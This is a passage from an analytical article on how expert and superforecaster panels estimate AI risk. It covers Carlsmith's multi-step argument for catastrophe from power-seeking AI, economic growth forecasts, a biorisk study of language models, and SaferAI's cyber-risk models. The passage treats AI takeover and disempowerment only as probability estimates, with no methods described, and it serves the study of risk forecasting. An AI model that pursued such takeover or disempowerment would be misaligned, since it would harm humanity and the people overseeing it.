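Swapping the two groups' estimates for the technical steps changes the total by a factor of 1.15, while swapping their estimates for the social steps changes it by a factor of 49. The division between technical and social steps is debatable, since step 4 depends on both how AI systems behave and how people respond. If step 4 counts as technical, the two mixed chains give 0.47 and 3.9 per cent, so the remaining social steps still matter more. Choosing either group's estimate at each step gives 64 possible chains, with totals from 0.16 to 11.5 per cent.

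Making the same exchange between the two groups of superforecasters is a fairer test of matching, because both groups worked for the same company in the same month. If the AI experts answer the technical steps and the non-experts answer the social ones, the product is 1.5 per cent. This is higher than the product of either group's own answers, because each group happens to be less sceptical than the other about the steps it answers. The reverse assignment gives 0.08 per cent. Much of this gap comes from step 6. If both groups' answers to that step are set to 95 per cent, the products become 1.5 and 0.37 per cent.

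A matched chain can therefore produce an estimate outside the range of estimates from the groups that contributed to it. Nobody can say whether 1.5 per cent is more accurate than 0.16 or 0.75 per cent, because none of the steps has been scored.

The exchange also works only if everyone answered the same questions, and Aschenbrenner's answers show how this can fail. At step 5 he mostly counted only catastrophic takeovers, but at step 6 he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would not be catastrophic. This probably removes some of the harmless takeovers twice. His 20 per cent would mean something different in a chain where another person answered step 6.

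### Products and overall answers

The survey also asked for an overall probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six steps come true. Multiplying the six step probabilities gives the probability of the same event, so the answers are a poor source of independent direct estimates. Of the 18 superforecasters who gave a clear number in 2022, 13 gave roughly the product of their own step probabilities, and they may well have just multiplied them.

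A few people gave overall estimates that differed from the product of their steps. One AI expert's steps multiply to 0.007 per cent, but the expert's overall estimate was 5 per cent. Another's multiply to 0.4 per cent, with an overall estimate of 15 per cent. Among the non-experts, one person's steps gave 2.8 per cent and their overall estimate was 5 per cent, while another's steps gave 16 per cent and their overall estimate was 12 per cent. Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, estimated 65 per cent overall when his steps gave 44 per cent. The overall estimate was higher in four of these cases, but there are only five, and some people may have included catastrophes that the steps leave out.

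By May 2023 the superforecasters' median overall answer was 1 per cent, about five times the product of their medians for the steps. Taking medians can create such a gap by itself, so the gap doesn't prove that the steps made people underestimate the risk. In 2022, by contrast, the product of the medians was the larger figure, at 0.89 per cent, while the median of each person's own product was 0.14 per cent.

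This is because nearly everyone doubted some step, but which step varied from person to person. Of the 21 superforecasters, 20 gave at least one step a probability of 20 per cent or less. Each low answer sharply reduces that person's overall estimate, but has little effect on the step's median if most others answered higher.

The mean of the individual products is 1.5 per cent, about ten times their median, and two people's products account for four-fifths of that mean. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk was about 1.6 per cent.

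Good Judgment's superforecasters also answered questions that were not steps in Carlsmith's argument. They gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 per cent chance that loss of control would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4 per cent chance of such a catastrophe. The later deadline and the wider range of routes to catastrophe could explain why this is higher than 1 per cent. The superforecasters also thought AGI only half as likely by 2070 as the systems in step 1, which is harder to explain. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ but questioned whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

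### Were the same people low on every step?

If the same people were optimistic at every step, their errors would compound along the chain. A rank correlation can test for this pattern. It is 1 if people's answers put them in the same order on two steps, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the ten reviewers who answered all of the first five steps, the correlation averages about 0.3 across the ten pairs of steps. The strongest correlation, 0.83, is between the difficulty of alignment and permanent disempowerment.

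For the 20 superforecasters who answered every step, the average correlation across the same ten pairs of steps is close to zero. Those who gave a trillion-dollar failure a low probability were hardly more likely than the others to doubt that a failure would lead to disempowerment.

The samples are small, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But several of the reviewers plausibly had a settled view of AI risk that shaped all their answers, while the superforecasters considered each step more separately. Or the superforecasters may have interpreted the steps differently, which would also weaken the correlations.

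### Other forecasters and later forecasts

Samotsvety, a forecasting team that includes a few superforecasters, was less sceptical than Good Judgment's group. It discussed Carlsmith's report section by section. Its members did not publish answers to the six steps, but 11 of them gave a combined 38 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Good Judgment's figure was 6 per cent, for the narrower question about loss of control. Some of Samotsvety's members had already been heavily involved in effective altruism, but the five who had not still gave 23 per cent. People with good forecasting records can evidently give very different answers, so "superforecasters" is too loose a description of who should answer a step.

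No group appears to have published a new set of answers to Carlsmith's steps since May 2023. The last individual review, by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, appeared that July and gave an overall probability of 12 per cent. Every set of answers predates most of the recent progress in AI. In 2022 five of the 21 superforecasters gave step 1 a probability of 20 per cent or less, and they would probably give a higher one now. But raising step 1 to 100 per cent would only increase the superforecasters' total from 0.21 to 0.26 per cent, and the reviewers' from 8.9 to 12.7 per cent. The two groups' totals would move much closer together only if faster progress also changed their answers to the later steps.

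## Do groups disagree more about AI capabilities or about their effects?

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do but disagreed about its effects. However, only a few dozen people answered that survey, and all of them had just read one author's argument. In two larger studies, people separately forecast how far AI would advance and how it would affect the American economy, in one study, or the risk of epidemics, in the other. In the economic study, people disagreed much more about effects than about capabilities, and usually more within professions than between them. In the epidemic study, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, but both expected an important capability to arrive years later than it did. Correcting that date could multiply the estimated risk by as much as five.

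### Three scenarios for 2030

In 2025 Tom Cunningham compared forecasts of AI and economic growth and concluded that forecasters disagreed about the AI, not the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this claim between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

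Participants read about three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely firms use it.

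Each participant then estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. The table gives the averages.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 61% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 55% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 59% |

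The AI experts were barely more optimistic about AI than the economists, and the public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability.

### Growth in each scenario

The groups differed more when they assumed a scenario and forecast its effects. These are the median forecasts of average annual growth in American GDP over 2045–2049. Growth in 2025 was about 2.4 per cent.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
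|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The AI experts expected more growth from moderate progress than the economists expected from rapid progress. Economists often wrote that technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

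The three specialist groups agreed more closely about work. In the rapid scenario, their medians for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 were between 54 and 55 per cent, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025. The public's median was 58 per cent. On inequality, the superforecasters expected the richest tenth of households to own 75 per cent of the country's wealth in 2050, while the other groups all expected about 80 per cent.

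### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues compared the two kinds of disagreement using a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of a set of forecasts among its sources. For several outcomes, participants had given a best guess and the values they thought the true figure had a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of falling below. They answered once without assuming any scenario and once assuming the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers.

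Participants did not give such ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers combined those two and worked backwards from the overall and rapid-progress forecasts. Suppose an economist expects 2.5 per cent growth overall, gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and expects 3.3 per cent growth if it happens. Expected growth without rapid progress must then be (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86, or about 2.4 per cent. The same method gives the variance. The researchers excluded answers that implied a negative variance, which is impossible. For growth over 2025–2029, this removed 7 per cent of the economists' forecasts and 22 per cent of the AI experts'.

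Karger and colleagues illustrate the next stage with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it. For both forecasters, the standard deviation of growth is 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 points without it.

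A's forecast counts four times as much as B's in the rapid scenario, because A thinks that scenario four times as likely. Average growth there is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 per cent. Without rapid progress, A's weight is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, which gives 2.24 per cent. The gap between the two averages, d, is 5.36 points. If p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, the variance has these four parts:

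| Part of the variance | Calculation | Two invented forecasters | Economists, growth over 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about capabilities | Variance of p between forecasters × d² | 0.65 (11%) | 0.3% |
| Uncertainty about capabilities | Average of p(1 − p) × d² | 4.74 (78%) | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about effects | Variance between forecasters' expected growth in the same scenario | 0.19 (3%) | 16.1% |
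| Uncertainty about effects | Average variance of each forecaster's own forecast in a given scenario | 0.47 (8%) | 78.7% |

Unlike A and B, who disagree mainly about capabilities, the real economists disagreed mainly about effects. Disagreement about effects accounted for about 54 times as much of the variance in their growth forecasts as disagreement about capabilities did. That ratio is so large partly because variance squares every difference. Disagreement about effects typically moved an economist's growth forecast by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.08 for disagreement about capabilities.

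Economists disagreed about capabilities. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But the decomposition implies that they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. A 13-point difference in probability therefore changes the growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points.

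Most of the variance comes from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts, and overlooking this can make disagreement about capabilities seem larger than it was. For example, Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2 per cent of the variance to disagreement about capabilities. That figure is the sum of the first two rows of the table, and nearly all of it is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

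The pattern was similar in every group. The table gives each kind of disagreement as a share of the total variance.

| Group | Growth over 2025–2029: effects | Growth over 2025–2029: capabilities | Adults in the labour force, 2050: effects | Adults in the labour force, 2050: capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16.1% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| AI experts | 14.3% | 0.5% | 61.7% | 0.7% |
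| Superforecasters | 10.8% | 0.5% | 25.4% | 0.2% |
| Public | 17.5% | 0.8% | 40.9% | 0.2% |

### Capability disagreements that count as effects

The decomposition understates disagreement about capabilities because it treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of their probabilities running from 17 to 60 per cent. An economist who expects slow progress will forecast less growth than one who expects moderate progress, and the decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the published quartiles and medians suggests that counting it as disagreement about capabilities would raise the capabilities share for growth over 2025–2029 from 0.3 to about 2 per cent and lower the effects share from 16 to about 14 per cent, which would still be far larger.

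A more serious problem with the forecasts for 2050 is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, but growth in the late 2040s will depend on the AI systems in use then. Two economists who assume the same rapid progress by 2030 could disagree about the next 15 years of AI research, and this would look like a disagreement about economics. This may be one reason why the effects share for economists' labour force forecasts rises from 11.6 per cent for 2030 to 39.7 per cent for 2050. The results for 2030 are therefore better evidence against Cunningham's claim.

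Participants may also have pictured different AI systems when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues accept this but think it had a limited effect. People who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

The sample may also be missing the experts most confident of very fast progress, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. They invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. Adding people who hold that view could increase disagreement about both capabilities and effects, since someone who is nearly certain of rapid progress may also expect it to transform the economy.

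In February 2026, members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main study, yet the median economist in each sample forecast 2.5 per cent growth over 2025–2029. This is what one would expect if beliefs about capabilities have little influence on growth forecasts for 2030, but it is only a partial check because the two samples contain different people.

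LEAP also included computer scientists, who were more cautious than the economists about AI progress, their own subject, but less cautious about its effect on growth. Their median probability for rapid progress was 15 per cent, compared with the economists' 20. If rapid progress did happen, they expected annual growth of 5.5 per cent in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 4.

### Differences within a profession

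A matched-panel design assumes that people's professions predict their answers fairly well. In this survey, profession was a weak predictor of answers about capabilities. The groups' average probabilities for slow progress ranged from 38 to 45 per cent, while the middle half of the AI experts' answers alone ranged from 16.5 to 60. A few AI experts picked at random could easily be more pessimistic than a panel of economists.

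Profession also explains little of the spread in growth forecasts for the late 2040s. The standard deviation was 2.17 percentage points for economists, 2.29 for AI experts and 2.24 for the two groups combined. If the groups had disagreed strongly, the combined spread would have been wider than either group's own.

The main exception is growth after rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median was 1.8 percentage points above the economists', a gap wider than the range covered by the middle half of the economists (3.0 to 4.5 per cent). The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 3.1 to 10 per cent. A panel of economists would probably give a fairly predictable answer, while the answer from a panel of AI experts would depend heavily on who joined.

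### Exchanging the two steps

One group's probabilities for the scenarios can again be combined with another group's growth forecasts. The table shows the results for 2045–2049. This new calculation from the published figures multiplies each scenario's average probability by the median growth forecast for that scenario, then adds the three products.

| Probabilities of the scenarios from | Economists' growth forecasts | AI experts' growth forecasts | Superforecasters' growth forecasts |
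|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.59% | 3.64% | 2.64% |
| AI experts | 2.61% | 3.68% | 2.67% |
| Superforecasters | 2.53% | 3.53% | 2.60% |

Changing who answers the effects step moves the forecast by up to 1.07 percentage points, compared with at most 0.15 for the capability step. When AI experts answer the capability step and economists answer the effects step, on growth, the forecast is 2.61 per cent, almost exactly the same as when economists answer both.

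Even a large change in the economists' view of AI progress would not bring their forecast close to the AI experts' forecast. If the economists doubled their probability of rapid progress to 28 per cent and reduced their other two probabilities in proportion, their forecast would rise from 2.59 to 2.74 per cent. If they were certain of rapid progress, it would be 3.5 per cent, still below the AI experts' 3.68 per cent.

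However, 3.68 per cent overstates what a typical AI expert believes, because the AI experts' median forecast with no scenario assumed was 3.0 per cent. Combining medians can create such a gap, as it did with Carlsmith's steps, but the gap is only about 0.1 points for economists and superforecasters.

The choice between economists and AI experts for this step of the chain therefore depends on which group is better at forecasting growth in a world with very capable AI. Economists know how earlier technologies spread, and AI experts may have a clearer idea of how AI differs from them. Karger and colleagues plan to compare the groups' forecasts with what happens, but the earliest long-range forecasts run to 2030, and if the rapid scenario never occurs, nobody will be able to check the forecasts about it.

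### When the capability step matters more

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of epidemics has the same two steps, but its capability step can change the answer several-fold. For the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* ("LLM" stands for large language model), researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again for each of 13 possible advances in AI, assuming that tests in early 2026 had confirmed that advance.

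The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers. Some other advances raised the risk by about as much.

Both groups expected such capabilities in about 2030 or later, and most participants placed the virology result after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another listed capability, a strong score on long written questions about biological risk.

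Treating 0.3 per cent as the risk without the capability, and writing c for the probability that AI has it, the overall risk is:

annual risk = (1 − c) × 0.3% + c × 1.5% = 0.3% + c × 1.2%

The risk is 0.42 per cent if c, the probability of the capability, is 10 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if c is 100 per cent, as the test result implies. A panel that put c at 10 per cent would therefore have made the final estimate too low by a factor of 3.6, even if the biologists' answers about harm were exactly right.

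The 0.3 per cent was an overall forecast, so it should already include some chance that AI would have the capability. If a forecaster gave that a 10 per cent chance, their forecast without the capability would be about 0.17 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 1.5 is roughly 0.3. A chance above 20 per cent would be inconsistent with their overall forecast, since 20 per cent of 1.5 is already 0.3. On either reading, the forecast should rise to 1.5 per cent once they learn that the capability exists.

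The capability step has more influence here because d, the gap between the outcomes with and without the capability, is larger. In the economists' forecasts, rapid progress added about one percentage point to growth of 2 or 3 per cent. In the epidemic study, a single capability multiplied the risk by five. Disagreement about capabilities matters most when an outcome is very unlikely without the capability, as it is in most chains of events leading to AI catastrophe.

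### Does the higher risk follow?

Later forecasts cast some doubt on the 1.5 per cent estimate. In the laboratory-trial survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3 per cent, although AI had already passed the virology test. The two studies had different respondents and defined the outbreak differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Some respondents may not have known about the test result, and others may have expected safeguards to work. But respondents who believed both the earlier conditional forecast and the test result should have given much higher estimates.

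Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. Respondents associated that result with a doubling of the risk. It is odd that they expected a smaller increase from a large practical benefit to real people than from a good test score, which they associated with a fivefold increase. People may take an imagined test score as a sign of much broader progress, but not read the same meaning into the actual score. This would be the opposite of the error Yudkowsky expected, in which forecasters adjust too little for a surprise they have only imagined.

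The harm also depends on what companies and governments do. In one of the 2025 study's scenarios, AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. The forecast fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies both kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and the law also required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all these safeguards are adopted, the risk is about 0.83 per cent. Forecasting whether safeguards will be adopted matters almost as much as forecasting capabilities, and neither biologists nor AI researchers are obvious experts on whether governments will pass such laws.

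### AI specialists and the capability step

The biology study seems to make a good case for giving the capability step to AI specialists, since its panels of biologists, biosecurity experts and generalists were wrong by several years. But AI specialists have also underestimated progress on tests. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave the benchmark results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. These averages can be used for c as a rough guide to what each group might have said about the virology test. The annual risk is then 0.60 per cent with the experts' figure and 0.42 per cent with the superforecasters'. Using the experts instead of the superforecasters would have closed only about a sixth of the gap to 1.5 per cent.

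*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, also urges caution about their forecasts, warning that they have no known skill at forecasting in general and that the wording of a question can change their answers substantially. It still describes them as among the best-placed people to make an informed guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop.

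That is a reasonable argument for including AI specialists on the capability panel, but a weak one for excluding everyone else. In the economic study, the specialists' average probabilities were so close to everyone else's that the choice of panel hardly affected the result. In the biology study, specialists would probably have helped, but testing a current model helped much more. Researchers should check whether AI can already pass a test before asking any panel when it will.

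A chain makes it easy to use such a result, because researchers can change a 10 per cent probability to 100 per cent and keep the biologists' other answers. They should still ask the biologists again, since the later median of 0.3 per cent suggests that experts may judge a capability differently once it exists.

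## How have Delphi studies of AI risk divided the questions?

Delphi studies have divided AI risk by type and by step, but neither approach has matched a separate panel of experts to each step. The largest study gave each type of risk, such as fraud or cyberattacks, to people who said they knew about it. The non-profit SaferAI divided risks into chains of steps, but deliberately had the same experts answer every step. SaferAI and others have also tried replacing human experts with language models. That would make separate panels very cheap, but the simulated experts have so far been too alike to count as separate.

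### A panel for each type of risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons. The survey pre-filled each participant's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

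For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where an AI catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity. Participants answered once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average answers for the five most severe risks.

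| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
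| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which companies or states release systems before they are safe.

Under business as usual, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, they still gave all 24 at least a 5 per cent chance, and five stayed above 10 per cent: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Participants thought AI users and the general public were most vulnerable. They held developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks.

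### How specialised the panels were

Each of the 24 risks had a panel of at least 34 people, so the 272 participants must have rated an average of at least three risks each. The largest panel included 60 per cent of all participants. It was evidently easy to claim relevant knowledge, and the panels had many members in common, so they probably shared some errors.

Using different panels also makes the risks harder to compare. The people who rated dangerous capabilities gave a higher chance of catastrophe than the people who rated false information. The first risk may be worse, or it may attract more pessimistic researchers. Some people rated both risks, and Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so comparing only those people's answers could help separate the two explanations.

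One question went to all participants. They chose, from all 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. There was little consensus, as the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in 26.8 per cent of the lists, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if the choices were random. Some of the choices matched the specialists' ratings, but the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among all participants' concerns and 20th in the specialists' severity ratings.

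Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may stand out to them more. This would be a reason to prefer specialists, but the two questions also asked different things. Someone could reasonably be very concerned about a harm that is almost certain but rarely catastrophic. To measure the effect of using specialists, the researchers would have had to ask everyone to rate the severity of all 24 risks, making an already long survey much longer.

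Specialists may also overestimate the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that asking them only about their own areas may raise the estimates further. They still chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They report that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which for an estimate of 10 per cent means anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent.

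### Why the answers do not form a chain

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a total probability of catastrophe from the 18 risks, since they did not ask for one and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If each risk had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But if the same few events counted under many of the headings, the total could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the figure for the highest single risk. A biological weapon made with AI help, for example, plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

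The study also has no estimate of how likely the mitigations are, which a forecast would need. Participants estimated the risk with and without them. If the mitigations have a 50 per cent chance of happening, the risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is about 17 per cent. Political scientists might be better placed than AI specialists to estimate the chance of mitigation, so this step would suit a second panel.

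The study matched experts to types of risk, and each panel answered every question about its own risk. For example, the people who rated cyberattacks also judged how vulnerable 14 industries were, from finance to agriculture, and who should be responsible for prevention. The results can help organisations decide which risks to study first, but they provide little evidence on whether forecasts would be more accurate if each step went to a different panel with the relevant expertise.

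### One panel for a whole chain

SaferAI's method does use chains. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack in a year by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = number of groups that try × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The chance of success itself depends on a chain of conditional steps.

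The researchers first use historical records to estimate each factor without AI. Experts then estimate how the factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. The question defines that ability by the hardest task the system can reliably solve on a standard test, and the experts give an estimate for each of about five difficulty levels. The researchers can test current systems and look up the corresponding estimates, so they don't need a capability panel to forecast when AI will reach each level.

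The experts follow a variant of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They write down their own estimates, discuss them as a group, then revise them individually. The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, not reaching a consensus, and the researchers combine the final answers mathematically. Superforecasters, who are generalists, lead the discussion and look for weaknesses in the experts' reasoning, but leave the estimates to the experts.

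Murray and colleagues kept the same experts for the whole model because they thought experts would make many of the estimates better after making the others. Someone who has just estimated how often one step succeeds has a clearer picture of the attackers who reach the next step. They also worried that experts estimating very narrow steps might each imagine a different way of completing them, so the combined estimates would not describe a coherent scenario. This can happen within a single panel too, but separate panels would have fewer chances to notice it.

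A small test suggests that specialists can at least recognise bad numbers in their own field. The researchers falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, and it doesn't show whether a generalist would have caught the same errors.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

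Using one panel also affects how the estimates are combined. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues sample one expert at a time because an expert's answers to different questions tend to be correlated. Multiplying the panel's averages would ignore this correlation, as in the earlier example where the forecast fell from 24 to 18 per cent. A matched-panel design can't use this method unless some members of each panel also estimate the other steps.

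However, keeping the answers together does not capture every dependence. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, and that their model leaves this out. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, have the same concern about AI risk models in general. Fixing the AI system's ability removes one common cause of dependence, since every step then refers to the same system, but other causes remain, such as the quality of the victims' defences.

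### What the method asks of experts

A SaferAI model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Such people are hard to recruit, as participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also noted. For the ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. They had enough human experts for only one of their nine models.

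The nine experts' answers varied in quality. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain and to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the estimate's distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the average, and others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked a factor's value without AI and estimated that AI would reduce the factor to a third of that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

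These could be signs of fatigue, since each expert had 50 sets of estimates to complete. The researchers could have divided the ten factors among five matched panels, so that each person completed only ten sets. But they would have needed more experts in total, and a panel that answered only two factors would have learned less about the rest of the attack.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100 per cent. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. If researchers can get specialists for only a few factors, it may be best to assign them to the quantities.

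### Two groups, two answers

An earlier pilot shows how much an expert's answer can depend on whom they talk to. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step of an attack and assumed it had a 25 per cent chance of success without AI. They chose five test tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how likely the step would be to succeed if each task were the hardest the attackers' AI system could solve.

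The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven took part to the end. They then excluded two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task. The table averages the published individual estimates, before and after discussion, of the five people who answered every question.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (3 people): before | Group A: after | Group B (2 people): before | Group B: after |
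|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 30.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 41.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

Discussion narrowed the disagreement within each group but not between the two groups. In group A, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates fell from 15.6 to 6.6 percentage points. In group B, it fell from 1.5 to 0.2. The average gap between the two groups rose from 16.3 to 16.9 points.

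The groups disagreed about what the test tasks mean. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solved the harder tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, unlike real attacks, in which many problems are connected. One member of group B wrote that, after the discussion, they should focus more on whether a task resembled a real network and less on how hard it was.

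Professional background probably does not explain the split. Murray and colleagues had put people from the same organisation in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in both. With so few people, those with similar views may have ended up together by chance. Each discussion could also have influenced the group's first estimates for the tasks that followed. Whatever the cause, the two groups gave estimates of 38 and 72 per cent for this step at the hardest level.

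Replacing a capability panel with a test result also failed to remove the problem of handing over from one step to the next. The experts still had to work out what else an AI system could do if it could solve a particular puzzle, and they disagreed about this. Adding more experts would not necessarily settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real situation, such as trials that compare people's performance with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues similarly see the heavy use of expert judgement as partly compensating for tests that do not measure what risk models need.

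### Simulated experts

For its other eight models, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts. The researchers wrote five personas, each describing an imaginary cybersecurity specialist with a different background. They used a single round of estimates because a second had made little difference. A human expert then checked the results for implausible numbers.

The simulated experts also answered the ransomware questions, for comparison with the nine people. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. Such differences compound, so if three factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is lower by a factor of 37. The human experts expected a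 much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

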